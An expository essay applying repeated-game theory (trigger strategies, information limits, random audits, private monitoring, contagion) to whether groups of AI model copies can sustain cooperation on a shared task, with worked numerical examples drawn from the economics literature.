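Abreu and colleagues found in their 1991 paper that when players are very patient, reporting accumulated information later makes cooperation easier. Suppose an operator publishes the totals only every second round, and the copies punish only if both rounds had two or more failures. A copy that defects in one of those rounds still makes punishment 4.1 times as likely. But the group now bears the loss from false alarms only once every two rounds, so the average loss falls from 0.115 to about 0.058 a round. This requires a δ of about 0.98. It also requires that no copy gets early hints about the first total, even by noticing its own slip, because a copy that thinks the first round went well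 will see less risk of punishment for defecting in the second.

At the other extreme, constant updates can rule out cooperation completely. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* proves that two firms selling the same good can't collude if noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and they can respond to it quickly. Allowing the firms to pay each other doesn't help. Although the result is about competing firms, it is a reason to doubt that copies would cooperate more with a live usage dashboard than with a periodic report.

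The other assumption is equal treatment. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) explains how Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin dropped it in 1994. They showed that sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to full cooperation if the signals make one player's deviations statistically distinguishable from another's. The players can then shift future payoffs from whoever more likely deviated to the others, instead of making everyone worse off.

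The theorem requires the players to be distinguishable under some pattern of play, which doesn't have to be full cooperation. When every copy is supposed to contribute, a missing contribution has the same effect on the total whoever withheld it. But suppose the plan tells copy 3 to hold back in a given round and the other nine to contribute. The total then tends to rise if copy 3 departs from the plan and to fall if copy 7 does. The running example therefore meets the theorem's conditions, and patient enough copies could avoid most of the loss by taking unequal roles. However, the theorem guarantees only that some δ below 1 is high enough, and that δ may be far above the values in the table. The strategies would also be much more complicated than a threshold and a punishment.

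### Forgiving and starting again

Green and Porter's firms return to cooperation after a fixed time, so a false alarm doesn't end it for good. In the running example, holding back for T rounds after every alarm has the same effect on incentives as holding back for ever with probability 1 − δᵀ. With the alarm at two failures, the punishment must last eight rounds at a δ of 0.85, six at 0.9, and five at 0.95 or 0.99. The six-round plan yields a surplus of 0.330, almost as much as the best value of 0.335. (The small difference arises because a punishment must last a whole number of rounds, so it deters slightly more than it needs to.)

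Patience doesn't remove the loss, because false alarms are just as frequent when the copies are more patient, and punishments can't get much shorter than five rounds. A group using the five-round plan spends about 30% of its time in punishment.

Yet *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* reports that Porter often found permanent reversion to be optimal, again because a harsher punishment lets the group require more failures before punishing. At a δ of 0.95, the five-round plan yields 0.328, while a plan with a threshold of three failures and a 43-round punishment yields 0.377. But these values give the most weight to early rounds, when the group has not yet had a false alarm. In the long run, the copies cooperate 67% of the time under the harsh plan and 70% under the lenient one. An operator that runs a service for years and counts every round equally would prefer the lenient plan.

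A group could return to cooperation when it sees a good signal instead of after a fixed time. Levin analyses such a rule for two players who see only a good or a bad result each round, and who cooperate after a good result and defect after a bad one. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 2 and a lone cooperator −1. Suppose the chance of a good result is 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.4 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. By Levin's conditions, the rule is an equilibrium only for a δ between about 0.77 and 0.91. If δ is lower, a player gains by defecting after a good result. If δ is higher, a player gains by cooperating alone after a bad result, because this makes a good result more likely, so neither can count on the other to carry out the punishment.

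The rule works even less well for ten copies if they use the same threshold to start and end punishment. When all ten mean to hold back, at least nine would have to contribute by mistake to end the punishment. The chance of that is about 2 in 100 billion per round, so the punishment would be effectively permanent. The copies would need either a much lower threshold for ending punishment or a punishment of fixed length.

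### What the copies must settle beforehand

All the copies must use the same threshold, the same punishment length and the same rule for returning to cooperation. Green and Porter say that firms could in principle reach such an agreement tacitly, but they find it more natural to assume an explicit one, because the plan is complex and the firms must coordinate closely.

Copies with a shared policy can have the same plan without negotiating. If training or instructions have given them the rule "after two or more failures, hold back for six rounds, then contribute", all ten will apply it to the same published count in the same way, unless something else in their contexts changes how they read it. The rule settles all three parts of the agreement, although a client's instructions may override it.

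The policy also doesn't tell a copy which round of a punishment the group is in. A copy that starts with an empty context halfway through a punishment can't work this out from the rule alone. It needs a record of past counts, and every copy must be able to see the same record. (If each copy saw a different count, the plan could fail even with identical rules.)

A copy that miscounts the rounds of a punishment can hurt itself or start another punishment. If it returns to contributing a round early, it contributes alone and loses 0.36 on average. If it returns a round late, it holds back while the other nine contribute, as a defector would, and raises the chance of a new alarm from 8.6% to 35.5%.

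Random punishment also needs a shared source of randomness. If the rule is to act on 44% of alarms and each copy makes its own draw, all ten will reach the same decision only about 0.3% of the time. Otherwise, some will hold back while the rest contribute. The copies can avoid this by all using the same published random number, or by using a fixed punishment length, which requires no draw.

Finally, the copies must punish even when they know nobody defected, which may be harder for them than for rival firms. Suppose one copy concludes from the record after an alarm that the failures were accidents, and considers contributing again. If it reasons evidentially, it will expect the other copies to reach the same conclusion from the same record, and all ten may return to cooperation at once. They would avoid several bad rounds, but a copy that foresees this would not be deterred from defecting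 by the prospect of an alarm.

This can happen even among copies that need the threat of punishment, such as those with urgent flags in the earlier example. After an alarm, all the copies see the same public count, so their decisions about whether to forgive may match closely. Copies that reason causally don't have this problem, because each takes the others' punishment as given and does best by joining in.

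## What changes when there are hundreds or millions of copies?

A published count of failures can sustain cooperation among ten copies, although false alarms reduce the gain. In a larger group, the same count is much weaker evidence of whether any one copy defected. Suppose N copies all intend to contribute and each independently fails 5% of the time. If one defects instead, the expected number of failures rises by 0.9, whatever the size of the group. But the number of accidental failures varies from round to round, and its standard deviation grows with the square root of N. It is 0.7 for ten copies, 22 for ten thousand and 218 for a million.

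A single defection in a large group therefore rarely decides whether the alarm goes off, so a copy that reasons causally has less to fear from defecting as the group grows. Even if the copies set the threshold where one defection matters most, that defection triggers the alarm in 57% of rounds among ten copies, 16% among a hundred, 1.6% among ten thousand and 0.16% among a million.

### Players too small to notice

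Economists first studied this problem in markets. In *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* (1980), Green asked whether many firms could sustain the kind of strategic equilibrium that George Stigler had described. He concluded that firms in a large market are too hard to observe to sustain it unless information is extraordinarily precise.

The argument depends on noise. In a model with infinitely many players, one player's action has no effect on the total, so nobody can detect a defection. If the number of players is finite and the total is exact, one missing contribution can be detected even among a billion. But when the total is noisy, a large finite group behaves much like an infinite one. Green proved this for trigger strategies. Hamid Sabourian extended the analysis in 1990, again for games in which the number of players taking each action matters but their identities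 don't. Both assumed that a small change in the group's overall behaviour changes the signal's probabilities only slightly, which independent errors guarantee.

*When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (1998), by Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, showed that watching each player separately may not solve the problem. It studied one large player facing many small ones, with signals that could distinguish between the small players. As long as there is noise and the number of actions the large player controls stays bounded, the equilibria still approach those of a game with infinitely many small players. For example, an operator might have a noisy record of every copy but only be able to keep the whole service running, slow it down or shut it off. With a million copies, one copy's record will almost never change the operator's choice. Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky reached related conclusions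 in 2000 and 2001 for groups that grow while the number of possible signals stays fixed.

These were results about the limit, so they did not say how large a group had to be. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Pai, Roth and Ullman, gave a numerical bound using differential privacy, a concept computer scientists developed to protect people's records in databases. A signal is (ε, γ)-differentially private if changing one player's action can multiply the probability of any event by at most e^ε and then add at most γ. What protects a person's privacy in a database also hides a defector. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then in every round the most a player could gain by deviating is

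δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

A player gives up the action with the highest immediate payoff only to avoid a worse future. Its whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − δ) times one round's payoff, and its action changes the probabilities of different futures by at most about ε + γ.

In the running example, suppose a monitor publishes the share of copies that contributed, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is one percentage point. One defection then changes the probability of any event by at most about 36/N. In a large group, a copy's gain from defecting (0.45) is a third of the range of its expected payoffs (1.35). At a δ of 0.99, the threat of punishment is therefore too weak to deter defection when 99 × 36/N is less than a third, which happens above roughly 11,000 copies. In groups larger than that, no equilibrium includes a round in which all copies intend to contribute.

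### A limit set by information

The bound above depends on the exact form of the noise. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky instead measure how much information the group receives, whatever its form. They use *channel capacity*, C, which is the most that one round's signal can reduce uncertainty about what all the copies actually did, under any pattern of play. A yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most one bit. An exact total can take N + 1 values, so it has a capacity of at most log₂(N + 1) bits, or about 20 bits for a million copies. A full list of their actions could carry a million bits.

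Their first theorem says that in any equilibrium, the gain a copy could make by deviating, averaged over all copies and over the whole game, is at most

√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/N) × κ × (payoff range).

Here C is measured in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The constant κ equals √2 × (1 − 2e)/e, where e is the error rate, or about 25.5 when e is 5%. Cooperation means passing up a gain from defecting, so when the bound is small, the copies can't cooperate much. How much they can cooperate depends on how the information per copy, C/N, compares with the discount rate, 1 − δ.

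The proof has three steps:

1. A copy gives up a gain only if defecting would change its future enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky's earlier inequality limits this by √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability) × (payoff range).
2. A copy can affect the signal only through what it actually does, and this is partly random. If its intention had a large effect on the signal, the signal would have to reveal a lot about what that copy did. Detectability is therefore at most κ² times the information the signal carries about that copy.
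3. Because errors are independent, information about one copy's error is not information about another's. The amounts for the separate copies therefore add up to at most C, and the average copy gets at most C/N.

The square root in the first step comes from averaging over time. Suppose the group reviews a copy's record about every 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is roughly how far ahead the copy looks. Accidental variation over that period grows with the square root of its length, so any one round is less likely to decide the review. If a patient copy looks 100 times further ahead, the strongest possible incentive in a given round therefore grows only about tenfold.

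In the running example, full cooperation requires the average copy to pass up 0.45. With a one-bit signal and a δ of 0.99, the theorem rules this out when

√(99 × 0.693/N) × 25.5 × 1.35 < 0.45,

which happens when N is above roughly 400,000. Other signals give very different limits:

| What the copies see each round | Most information it can carry | Full cooperation ruled out above |
|---|---|---|
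| One yes-or-no signal | 1 bit | about 400,000 copies |
| The exact total | log₂(N + 1) bits | about 9.3 million copies |
| An audit that reveals each action with 10% probability | 0.1N bits | no limit |
| Every copy's action | N bits | no limit |

The theorem also limits partial cooperation. With the one-bit signal, N copies can intend to contribute in at most a fraction √(400,000/N) of cases, averaged over the discounted game. The limit is half for 1.6 million copies and a tenth for 40 million. To avoid this limit at a δ of 0.99, the signal must carry at least one bit for every 400,000 copies.

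These limits are loose. An alarm that goes off when failures pass a threshold is a one-bit signal whose detectability is easy to calculate. Putting that detectability directly into the inequality from the first step rules out full cooperation above about 10,000 copies, rather than 400,000. Most of the difference comes from the second step, which has to cover every signal with the same capacity. Even groups well below 10,000 may be unable to cooperate, because the theorem gives only a necessary condition.

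Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound covers every equilibrium, however complicated the strategies. It also holds whoever receives the signal, even if each copy sees something different or only a mediator sees it and privately tells each copy what to do. For patient players, the bound is much stronger than the earlier results. If δ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the largest group that the theorem does not rule out becomes about ten times larger. With arguments like those of the earlier papers, it would become about a hundred times larger. However, the bound concerns behaviour averaged over the game, and Sugaya and Wolitzky do not claim the same improvement for each round taken separately.

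An average can also hide important individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a seller who chooses high or low quality for any number of buyers. The buyers want to buy if quality is high, so only the seller is tempted to cheat. If each player errs 5% of the time, a one-bit public report of the seller's actual quality sustains high quality at any δ above 0.54, even with a million buyers. A similar group of agents, in which every other copy depends on the work of one coordinating copy, could manage by monitoring only that copy.

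### The cost of threatening everyone

Sugaya and Wolitzky obtain a much harsher result for groups that can only punish everyone together, as Green and Porter's firms do with a price war. If the game is symmetric, the best such scheme is a *tail test*, which punishes everyone when the number of failures exceeds a threshold. The copies have to choose how many standard deviations above the expected number of failures to set the threshold. Call this number z.

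A large group has two requirements to meet:

- **The penalty must deter.** For errors that are roughly normally distributed, the probability that one copy tips the count over the threshold is proportional to φ(z)/√N, where φ is the height of the bell curve. That probability times the penalty must be at least the gain from defecting.
- **The penalty must not cost more than cooperation is worth.** The probability of a false alarm is roughly φ(z)/z when z is large. That probability times the penalty can't exceed the range of payoffs in a round.

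Dividing the first condition by the second removes the penalty and shows that z must grow at least in proportion to √N. The threshold then stays a fixed amount above the expected share of failures, so the probability of reaching it by accident falls exponentially with N. The probability that a single defection changes whether the threshold is reached also falls exponentially, and the penalty must grow exponentially to compensate. But the penalty can't exceed the value of a copy's whole future, which is proportional to 1/(1 − δ), so patience must grow exponentially too.

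The formula for the loss from false alarms gives the same condition in a simple form. In a large group, the gain from defecting and the surplus from cooperating are both close to 0.45, so cooperation is worth something only if one defection at least doubles the chance of an alarm. With a 5% error rate, this requires a threshold of about 10.3% of the group, more than twice the normal failure rate.

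The next table gives, for each group size, the smallest δ at which the copies can sustain cooperation by holding back forever after an alarm, using the best threshold for that size. The horizon is 1/(1 − δ), the total weight a copy gives to all rounds when the present round has a weight of 1.

| Copies | Best threshold | Lowest δ | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 failure | 0.76 | 4 rounds |
| 100 | 11 failures | 0.997 | about 330 rounds |
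| 1,000 | 103 failures | 1 − 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ | about 6 trillion rounds |

At one round per second, six trillion rounds take about 180,000 years. Beyond a thousand copies, each additional hundred multiplies the required horizon by roughly ten. A few dozen copies might be patient enough for a collective threat to work, but in practice a thousand could not be.

The general theorem covers what Sugaya and Wolitzky call *co-linear* equilibria, in which the players' future payoffs always lie along a line, so that either all players gain and lose together or one fixed set gains whenever the rest lose. They prove that such equilibria allow almost no cooperation in large groups unless 1/(1 − δ) grows nearly exponentially with N. This result holds regardless of channel capacity. Even a perfect list of who failed would not help if the copies' only response was to punish everyone, because the best such response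 needs only one bit, whether to punish or not. If 1/(1 − δ) grows somewhat faster than exponentially, a collective threat can work, such as a threat to punish everyone only when every copy fails.

Sugaya and Wolitzky connect the theorem to David Hume, who argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot. Each of the two neighbours knows that the whole project will be abandoned if he doesn't do his part, while one person among a thousand has little reason to expect that.

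### Why a total can't identify the defector

A group could avoid this problem by punishing only the copy that defected, but when all copies are supposed to contribute, the total is the same whichever copy defects. Any rule based on the total that punishes copy 3 for defecting must therefore punish it equally when copy 7 defects instead.

Excluding one randomly chosen copy after each alarm doesn't solve this. A defection that doubles the chance of an alarm doubles the chance of exclusion for every copy, not only the defector. The scheme therefore deters no better, relative to its false alarms, than collective punishment does, and each copy's expected penalty is only 1/N as large.

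The 1994 theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin requires signals that distinguish one player's deviations from another's, a condition economists call *identifiability*. If the copies have unequal roles, this condition can hold even when the group sees only a total, as with the ten copies.

The theorem holds the group's size fixed and lets δ approach 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain why its proof fails when N grows as well. The proof relies on rewarding and punishing players through small changes to their future payoffs, but small changes for each of a million players can add up to a large total change that the group may be unable to deliver. They conjecture that the approach still works if (1 − δ)N/η² approaches zero, where η measures how visible a single deviation is. For a published total, η falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, so the horizon would have to grow faster than N³, which is demanding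 but far less so than exponential growth. They have not proved the conjecture, so nobody knows how far unequal roles can help a large group that sees only a total.

### Auditing one copy in ten

Individual records remove the difficulty. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of being publicly audited in each round, and the group excludes any audited copy that failed to contribute. An excluded copy contributes nothing and receives nothing, and the remaining copies share the benefits.

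A copy that always intends to contribute fails an audit in 0.5% of rounds (10% of 5%), and a copy that defects fails one in 9.5%. A defection therefore makes exclusion 19 times as likely, and this ratio doesn't depend on how many other copies there are. A copy earns 0.475 a round on average while it remains in the group. By the same reasoning as for false alarms among ten copies, its best average payoff is

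0.475 − 0.45/(19 − 1) = 0.45.

Wrongful exclusions therefore reduce each copy's payoff by only 0.025 a round. Deterrence requires a δ of at least 0.917, whether there are a thousand copies or a billion. The collective threat deters defection at a lower δ among ten copies, but not among a hundred.

If the copies are more patient than this, temporary exclusion is enough. At a δ of 0.99, it needs to last only 12 rounds. A copy that always intends to contribute is then excluded about once every 200 rounds, so about 6% of the group is excluded at any time. In a group of a million, that is about 57,000 copies, nearly all of which did nothing wrong. But the rest keep cooperating, whereas a price war would stop everyone from cooperating.

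Auditing less often requires more patience (a higher δ) but doesn't make the evidence less reliable. In a large group, an audit rate of a requires a δ of at least 1/(1 + 0.9a), which is about 0.991 for a 1% audit rate and 0.9991 for a 0.1% rate. At a δ of 0.99, auditing just over 1.1% of copies is enough. This takes a capacity of about one bit for every 89 copies, while the first theorem requires one bit for every 400,000. The true minimum for this game is between these figures.

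All of this assumes that someone can exclude an individual copy, such as by revoking its access key, and that the copy can't return under a new name. If nobody can be cut off from the shared good, the group needs another way to treat one copy worse than the rest. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this is possible in the running example. Suppose that, leaving errors aside, most copies contribute in 80% of rounds while a punished copy must always contribute. In a large group, an ordinary copy earns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 a round and the punished one earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. However, the group gives up some cooperation in normal times, and the punished copy needs a reason to accept its worse role.

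Their second theorem shows that patient players can have reason to cooperate when the public signal consists of separate, independent reports about each player, as in a random audit. If the audit rate is η and (1 − δ) × (log N)/η approaches zero, the players can achieve essentially any payoffs that leave everyone somewhat better off than without cooperation. Log N only doubles when the group grows from a thousand copies to a million.

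The proof divides play into long blocks and gives each player a running score based only on reports about that player's own actions. At the end of a block, the players settle each score by making the next block slightly better or worse for that player. This fails if a run of bad luck makes someone's score too extreme to settle, because that player then has no reason to cooperate and everyone's behaviour must change. With more players, at least one is more likely to have such a run, and the log N accounts for this extra risk. The exclusion scheme avoids this problem because removing one copy leaves the others' payoffs unchanged.

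Together, the first two theorems nearly settle how much information a large group needs to cooperate. If (1 − δ)N/C becomes very large, no signal can support cooperation. If (1 − δ)N log N/C becomes very small, random audits with capacity C can. The two conditions differ only by a factor of log N, though the constants can still be far apart, as they are here. Audits are therefore close to the best use of limited information. A group that can't watch everyone does better to check a few members properly and punish them individually than to measure the total and threaten everyone.

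Large human groups seem to work this way. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of Quebec's federation of maple syrup producers, a government-approved cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors each producer's sales, and violators risk fines, searches, and losing their syrup or even their farms. Individual producers do not seem to fear starting a price war. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that controlled evidence is still scarce, and they suggest testing whether targeted punishment works better than collective punishment even when information is limited.

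### When copies fail together

All three theorems assume that the players' errors, or the reports about them, are independent. Copies with the same weights may not meet that assumption.

In an extreme case, copies never fail separately, but in 5% of rounds a shared fault stops all of them from contributing. If everyone intends to contribute, the total is always either N or zero, so a total of N − 1 occurs only if a copy defected. The group can ignore rounds with a total of zero and stop contributing permanently after any other shortfall. It then never punishes by mistake, and the required δ is about 0.51 for any large group. This collective threat works almost as well as it did without errors, whereas with independent errors it would need trillions of rounds.

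This is consistent with the theorems, because they require each copy to have some minimum rate of independent error. Sugaya and Wolitzky show how the first theorem changes as that assumption weakens. If errors are independent between groups of K players but not within them, KC replaces C, and the bound behaves as if there were only N/K players. If no players' errors are independent, the bound becomes √(δ/(1 − δ) × C) × κ × (payoff range), which no longer shrinks as N grows.

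How much this helps depends on the errors that copies still make separately. Suppose each copy also has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing in each round. Among a thousand copies, these failures cause a shortfall without any defection in only 0.1% of rounds, so a total of N − 1 is still strong evidence of defection. Among a million copies, they do so in 63% of rounds, and the same total is almost no evidence of defection. The first theorem does not capture this change well, because its constant κ grows as the independent error rate falls. With an error rate of one in a million, a one-bit signal and a δ of 0.99, the theorem rules out full cooperation only above about a quadrillion copies.

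Shared causes of failure can also make defectors harder to detect. Suppose task difficulty varies between rounds, so the whole group's failure rate is somewhere between 3% and 7%, but nobody knows where. Among a million copies, the number of failures then varies by tens of thousands, compared with hundreds if errors were independent. One defection pushes that number past a threshold in only about 0.002% of rounds, compared with 0.16% if errors were independent. To correct for a shared cause, the group would have to observe it.

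Sharing the same weights can make defection easier or harder to detect, depending on how copies fail. If faults affect all copies or none, a lone defector stands out. If faults affect an unpredictable fraction of copies, a defector is harder to detect than it would be among unrelated agents.

Random audits are less sensitive to this because they compare a copy's action with what it was supposed to do, not with a noisy total. But a fault that stops all copies at once would make every audited copy fail, and a strict rule would exclude a tenth of the group in one round. The group could excuse an audited copy when most of the others audited in that round also failed. A copy defecting alone couldn't exploit this, but copies with correlated decisions might defect together and look like a fault. The second theorem doesn't cover such a rule, because its proof depends on keeping each player's rewards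 separate from reports about the others. Sugaya and Wolitzky don't know whether the theorem extends to signals without that separation, and they leave open whether any version of their results holds under a weaker assumption than independent errors.

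## Can copies punish together when each has seen something different?

Random audits work in large groups because the auditor posts the results where every copy can read them. Often nobody posts anything, and a copy has only its own private signal, such as lines missing from a shared file. It must then decide whether to punish without knowing whether the others will punish too.

Two copies are enough to show the difficulty. The running example is not a dilemma for two copies, so this one uses the payoffs from Levin's game: 1 each if both contribute, 0 each if neither does, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone contributor. The copies always do what they intend. After each round, each copy gets a private signal of what the other did, and each signal has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. If the signals were always right, grim trigger would sustain cooperation at any δ of at least 0.5.

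### Why the simplest threat is empty

Suppose both copies follow grim trigger and both know it. In the first round, copy A contributes and then gets a signal that copy B held back. If A gave defection a probability of μ before the signal, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

0.95μ / (0.95μ + 0.05(1 − μ)).

| Probability of defection before the signal | After a bad signal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
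| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |

A knows that B's plan was to contribute, so A is in the top row. The signal must be an error.

A also learns nothing from its signal about what B saw. Whether A's own signal was good or bad, there is a 95% chance that B got a good one and will contribute in round two. A's best action in round two is therefore the same in both cases, and if A is patient, it keeps contributing. Each copy can work out that the other will ignore bad signals, so it loses nothing by holding back, and the threat of punishment does not deter it.

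The firms in Green and Porter's model punish even though they know nobody cheated, but only because they all see the same price and expect each other to react to it. Copy A has no such reason to expect copy B to punish, because the two have seen different things.

Suspicion doesn't build up later either. Neither copy acts on its signal from round one, so in round two each is again certain that the other is cooperating, and the same argument applies in every later round. If the copies did punish after bad signals, A would think in round two that there was a 5% chance B had already started punishing it, and a bad signal would raise that to one half. Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general version in 1991. According to Sekiguchi's summary in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2000), players with independent private signals who never randomise can in general only repeat an equilibrium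 of the one-round game, which in a dilemma means holding back in every round.

### Starting with some doubt

The first solution gave the players a reason to suspect each other. In *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 1997), each player randomises once, at the start, between grim trigger and defecting for ever, with probabilities that leave the other player indifferent between the two.

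At a δ of 0.57, each of the two copies should defect from the start about 5% of the time. After a bad signal in round one, A thinks it about as likely that B defected as that the signal was wrong. B may also have received a false signal, so A puts the chance that B will contribute next at 46%. At this δ, contributing is A's better choice only if that chance is at least 95%, so A punishes. After a good signal, the chance stays just above 95%, so A keeps contributing.

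The threat of punishment stays credible after a long run of good signals. Sekiguchi points out that a bad signal at that point has two equally likely explanations. Either the signal is wrong, or the other player got a wrong signal one round earlier and has already begun to punish. The chance that the other player is still cooperating is therefore at most about half.

The copies average 0.84 a round under this plan, and the average approaches 1 as signal errors become rarer. *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) shows that the method works for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs if signals are accurate enough. Under the paper's conditions, the method works here when δ is between about 0.57 and 0.74.

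Copies can be too patient to punish. At a δ of 0.9, a copy does better by contributing whenever the other copy has at least a 23% chance of still cooperating, so a copy that puts the chance at 46% won't punish. Patient copies can get around this by lowering their effective δ. They can draw a public random number after each round to decide whether to forget the history and start again, which at a δ of 0.9 would happen after about 37% of rounds. They can also divide the rounds among several separate games, a method Glenn Ellison introduced in 1994. At a δ of 0.99, the copies could run 55 games, play each one every 55th round, and never let a defection in one affect another.

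Bhaskar and Obara extend the result to larger groups, but only for nearly perfect signals. If each of ten copies gets a separate signal about each of the others, there are 90 signals a round. If each signal is wrong 5% of the time, all 90 are right in only 1% of rounds, so a group that punishes after any bad signal would stop cooperating almost immediately. Limiting false alarms to 5% of rounds would require each signal to be wrong no more than about once in 1,750 times.

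Bhaskar and Obara also find that players don't need to randomise if their errors tend to coincide. Suppose half of each copy's false signals come in rounds when the other copy's signal is false too. A bad signal in round one is still certainly an error, but now there is an even chance that the other copy has also seen one and is about to punish. Plain grim trigger is then an equilibrium for δ between about 0.56 and 0.73. Copies with the same weights that read the same confusing log may well misread each other in the same rounds. Such shared errors make punishment possible here, though they can make a public total harder to interpret.

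### Making beliefs irrelevant

Michele Piccione, followed by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki in 2002, instead constructed equilibria in which players randomise in almost every round, so as to keep the opponent indifferent between cooperating and defecting whatever either has seen. A player then doesn't need to work out what the other saw, because the answer would not change its best action. Economists call these equilibria *belief-free*.

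In the two-copy game at a δ of 0.9, such a plan has two rules:

- A copy that contributed and got a bad signal stops contributing with probability 14%.
- A copy that held back and got a good signal starts contributing again with probability 14%.

Otherwise each copy repeats its last action. Holding back gains a copy 1 in the present round, whatever the other does, but lowers the chance that the other contributes next round by 12.5 percentage points (90% of 14%). If the other does contribute next round, the copy gets an average of 0.89 more per round over the rest of the game than if the other holds back. Future rounds together count nine times as much as the present one, so the expected loss is 9 × 0.125 × 0.89, which is also 1. Two copies that start by contributing average 0.94 a round. A plan of this type exists at any δ above about 0.56.

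That is better than the trigger plan achieves, but the plan is sensitive to how often signals are wrong. If they are wrong 6% of the time instead of 5%, a copy facing this plan does better by always holding back. If they are wrong 4% of the time, it does better by always contributing, so it won't carry out its own part of the punishment. Even when the numbers are exactly right, neither copy gains anything by using the prescribed probabilities rather than others. Yuval Heller has criticised belief-free equilibria because small changes in how opponents behave can destabilise them. Sekiguchi suggests that players might find the simpler trigger plan easier to follow.

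Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski extended the belief-free idea to general games in 2006, still with nearly perfect monitoring. They divided play into long blocks and required each player to be indifferent only between plans for a whole block, so players could respond within a block to what they had seen. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, then proved a very general result for two players. If each player can receive enough different signals, sufficiently patient players can in almost all cases sustain any feasible payoffs that leave both better off than the worst the other could force on them. They can do this without talking or sharing a random number.

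So cooperation is possible in principle under private monitoring. But a yes-or-no signal may be too coarse for Sugaya's theorem to apply, and the theorem doesn't establish how patient a particular pair of copies would have to be. Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues write in *Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors* that earlier work sustained cooperation only in ideal situations.

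### Strangers without names

Copies may also keep changing partners. Suppose a marketplace pairs assistants at random each round, and each assistant sees what its partner does but not who its partner is. No assistant can then punish a particular defector. In the 1990s, Michihiro Kandori and Ellison showed that the group can still cooperate through *contagion*, in which a player who meets a defection defects against everyone from then on.

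When one copy defects, its partner starts defecting too, and in the next round those two cause two more to defect. The number of defecting copies roughly doubles each round until most meetings are between copies that are already defecting. Defection reaches nearly everyone in about 13 rounds in a group of a thousand, and about 24 in a group of a million. A defector therefore soon runs out of partners to exploit. It is harder to make a copy spread the punishment when it could slow the collapse by continuing to contribute. Kandori needed a condition on the payoffs to ensure this, and Ellison removed that condition. Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky later proved that patient, anonymous players can sustain a wide range of other outcomes too.

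Contagion punishes innocent copies by design, and Kandori warned that a little noise would destroy cooperation. If a thousand copies each defect by mistake 5% of the time, about fifty start the contagion in the first round, and over 95% of the group is defecting within six more rounds. Ellison found a version that survives such errors if players are patient enough. He was more worried about a player who always defects, because that player would keep the contagion going forever.

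*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that the problem extends beyond contagion. It assumes that some "bad" players always defect and that nobody knows exactly how many there are. If an ordinary player also always defects, everyone else faces exactly what they would have faced with one more bad player. When 50 and 51 bad players are about equally likely, the group can't respond much more harshly to 51 than to 50, so the ordinary player risks little extra punishment by defecting. This holds however patient the players are and whatever strategies they use.

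An earlier version, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), gives a simple bound. With the payoffs of the two-copy game, if each copy is independently bad with the same probability, an ordinary copy's average payoff can't exceed twice the probability of the most likely number of bad copies among the others. For a 5% chance that each copy is bad, this gives:

| Copies | Probability of the most likely number | Highest average payoff |
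|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18% | 0.004 |

Full cooperation would give 1. Uncertainty about the number of bad copies lowers the bound more than the number itself does. If everyone knew that exactly 50 were bad, the bound would rule nothing out, because a 51st copy acting like a bad one would be evidence of imitation.

Some copies could easily be bad players, for instance because a client has told them never to make concessions. If clients write such instructions independently, the theorem applies. But a faulty system prompt might affect either every copy or none. An ordinary copy would then know that no copy is bad, and the theorem would not rule out cooperation.

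Smaller groups are one remedy. If each copy is bad with probability ε and the gains from interaction grow steadily with group size, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the best group size is on the order of 1/ε, or 20 for a 5% chance. Names also help, but only if the copies are very patient. Each copy could play a separate two-player game with each partner, but partners in a large group of N copies rarely meet again, so the copies' horizon would have to be much longer than N rounds, or a million rounds for a million copies. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that without communication, cooperation fails if the horizon is much shorter than √N rounds, or a thousand rounds for a million copies. As with the limit on channel capacity in large groups, the reason is that a copy learns about only one partner per round, so it takes a long time to find out who the defectors are.

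### Looking up a partner's past

A copy could learn faster by checking a new partner's history. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) studies a very large population in which each player sees a few randomly drawn past actions of its partner before the two play. A small fraction of players follow fixed strategies regardless of their payoffs.

Their answer depends on whether defecting gains more against a partner who cooperates or one who defects. Let g be the gain in the first case and l the gain in the second. If g is larger than l, cooperation fails no matter how many of a partner's past actions the players see. A partner with a clean history will probably cooperate, so it is the most tempting one to defect against. Players who always defect therefore get better treatment than those who cooperate.

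If l is larger than g and players see at least two of their partner's actions, cooperation can survive. Players cooperate if the sample shows no defections, defect with some intermediate probability if it shows one, and defect if it shows two or more. Heller and Mohlin prove that this is essentially the only way to sustain full cooperation when players respond only to what they see of the partner.

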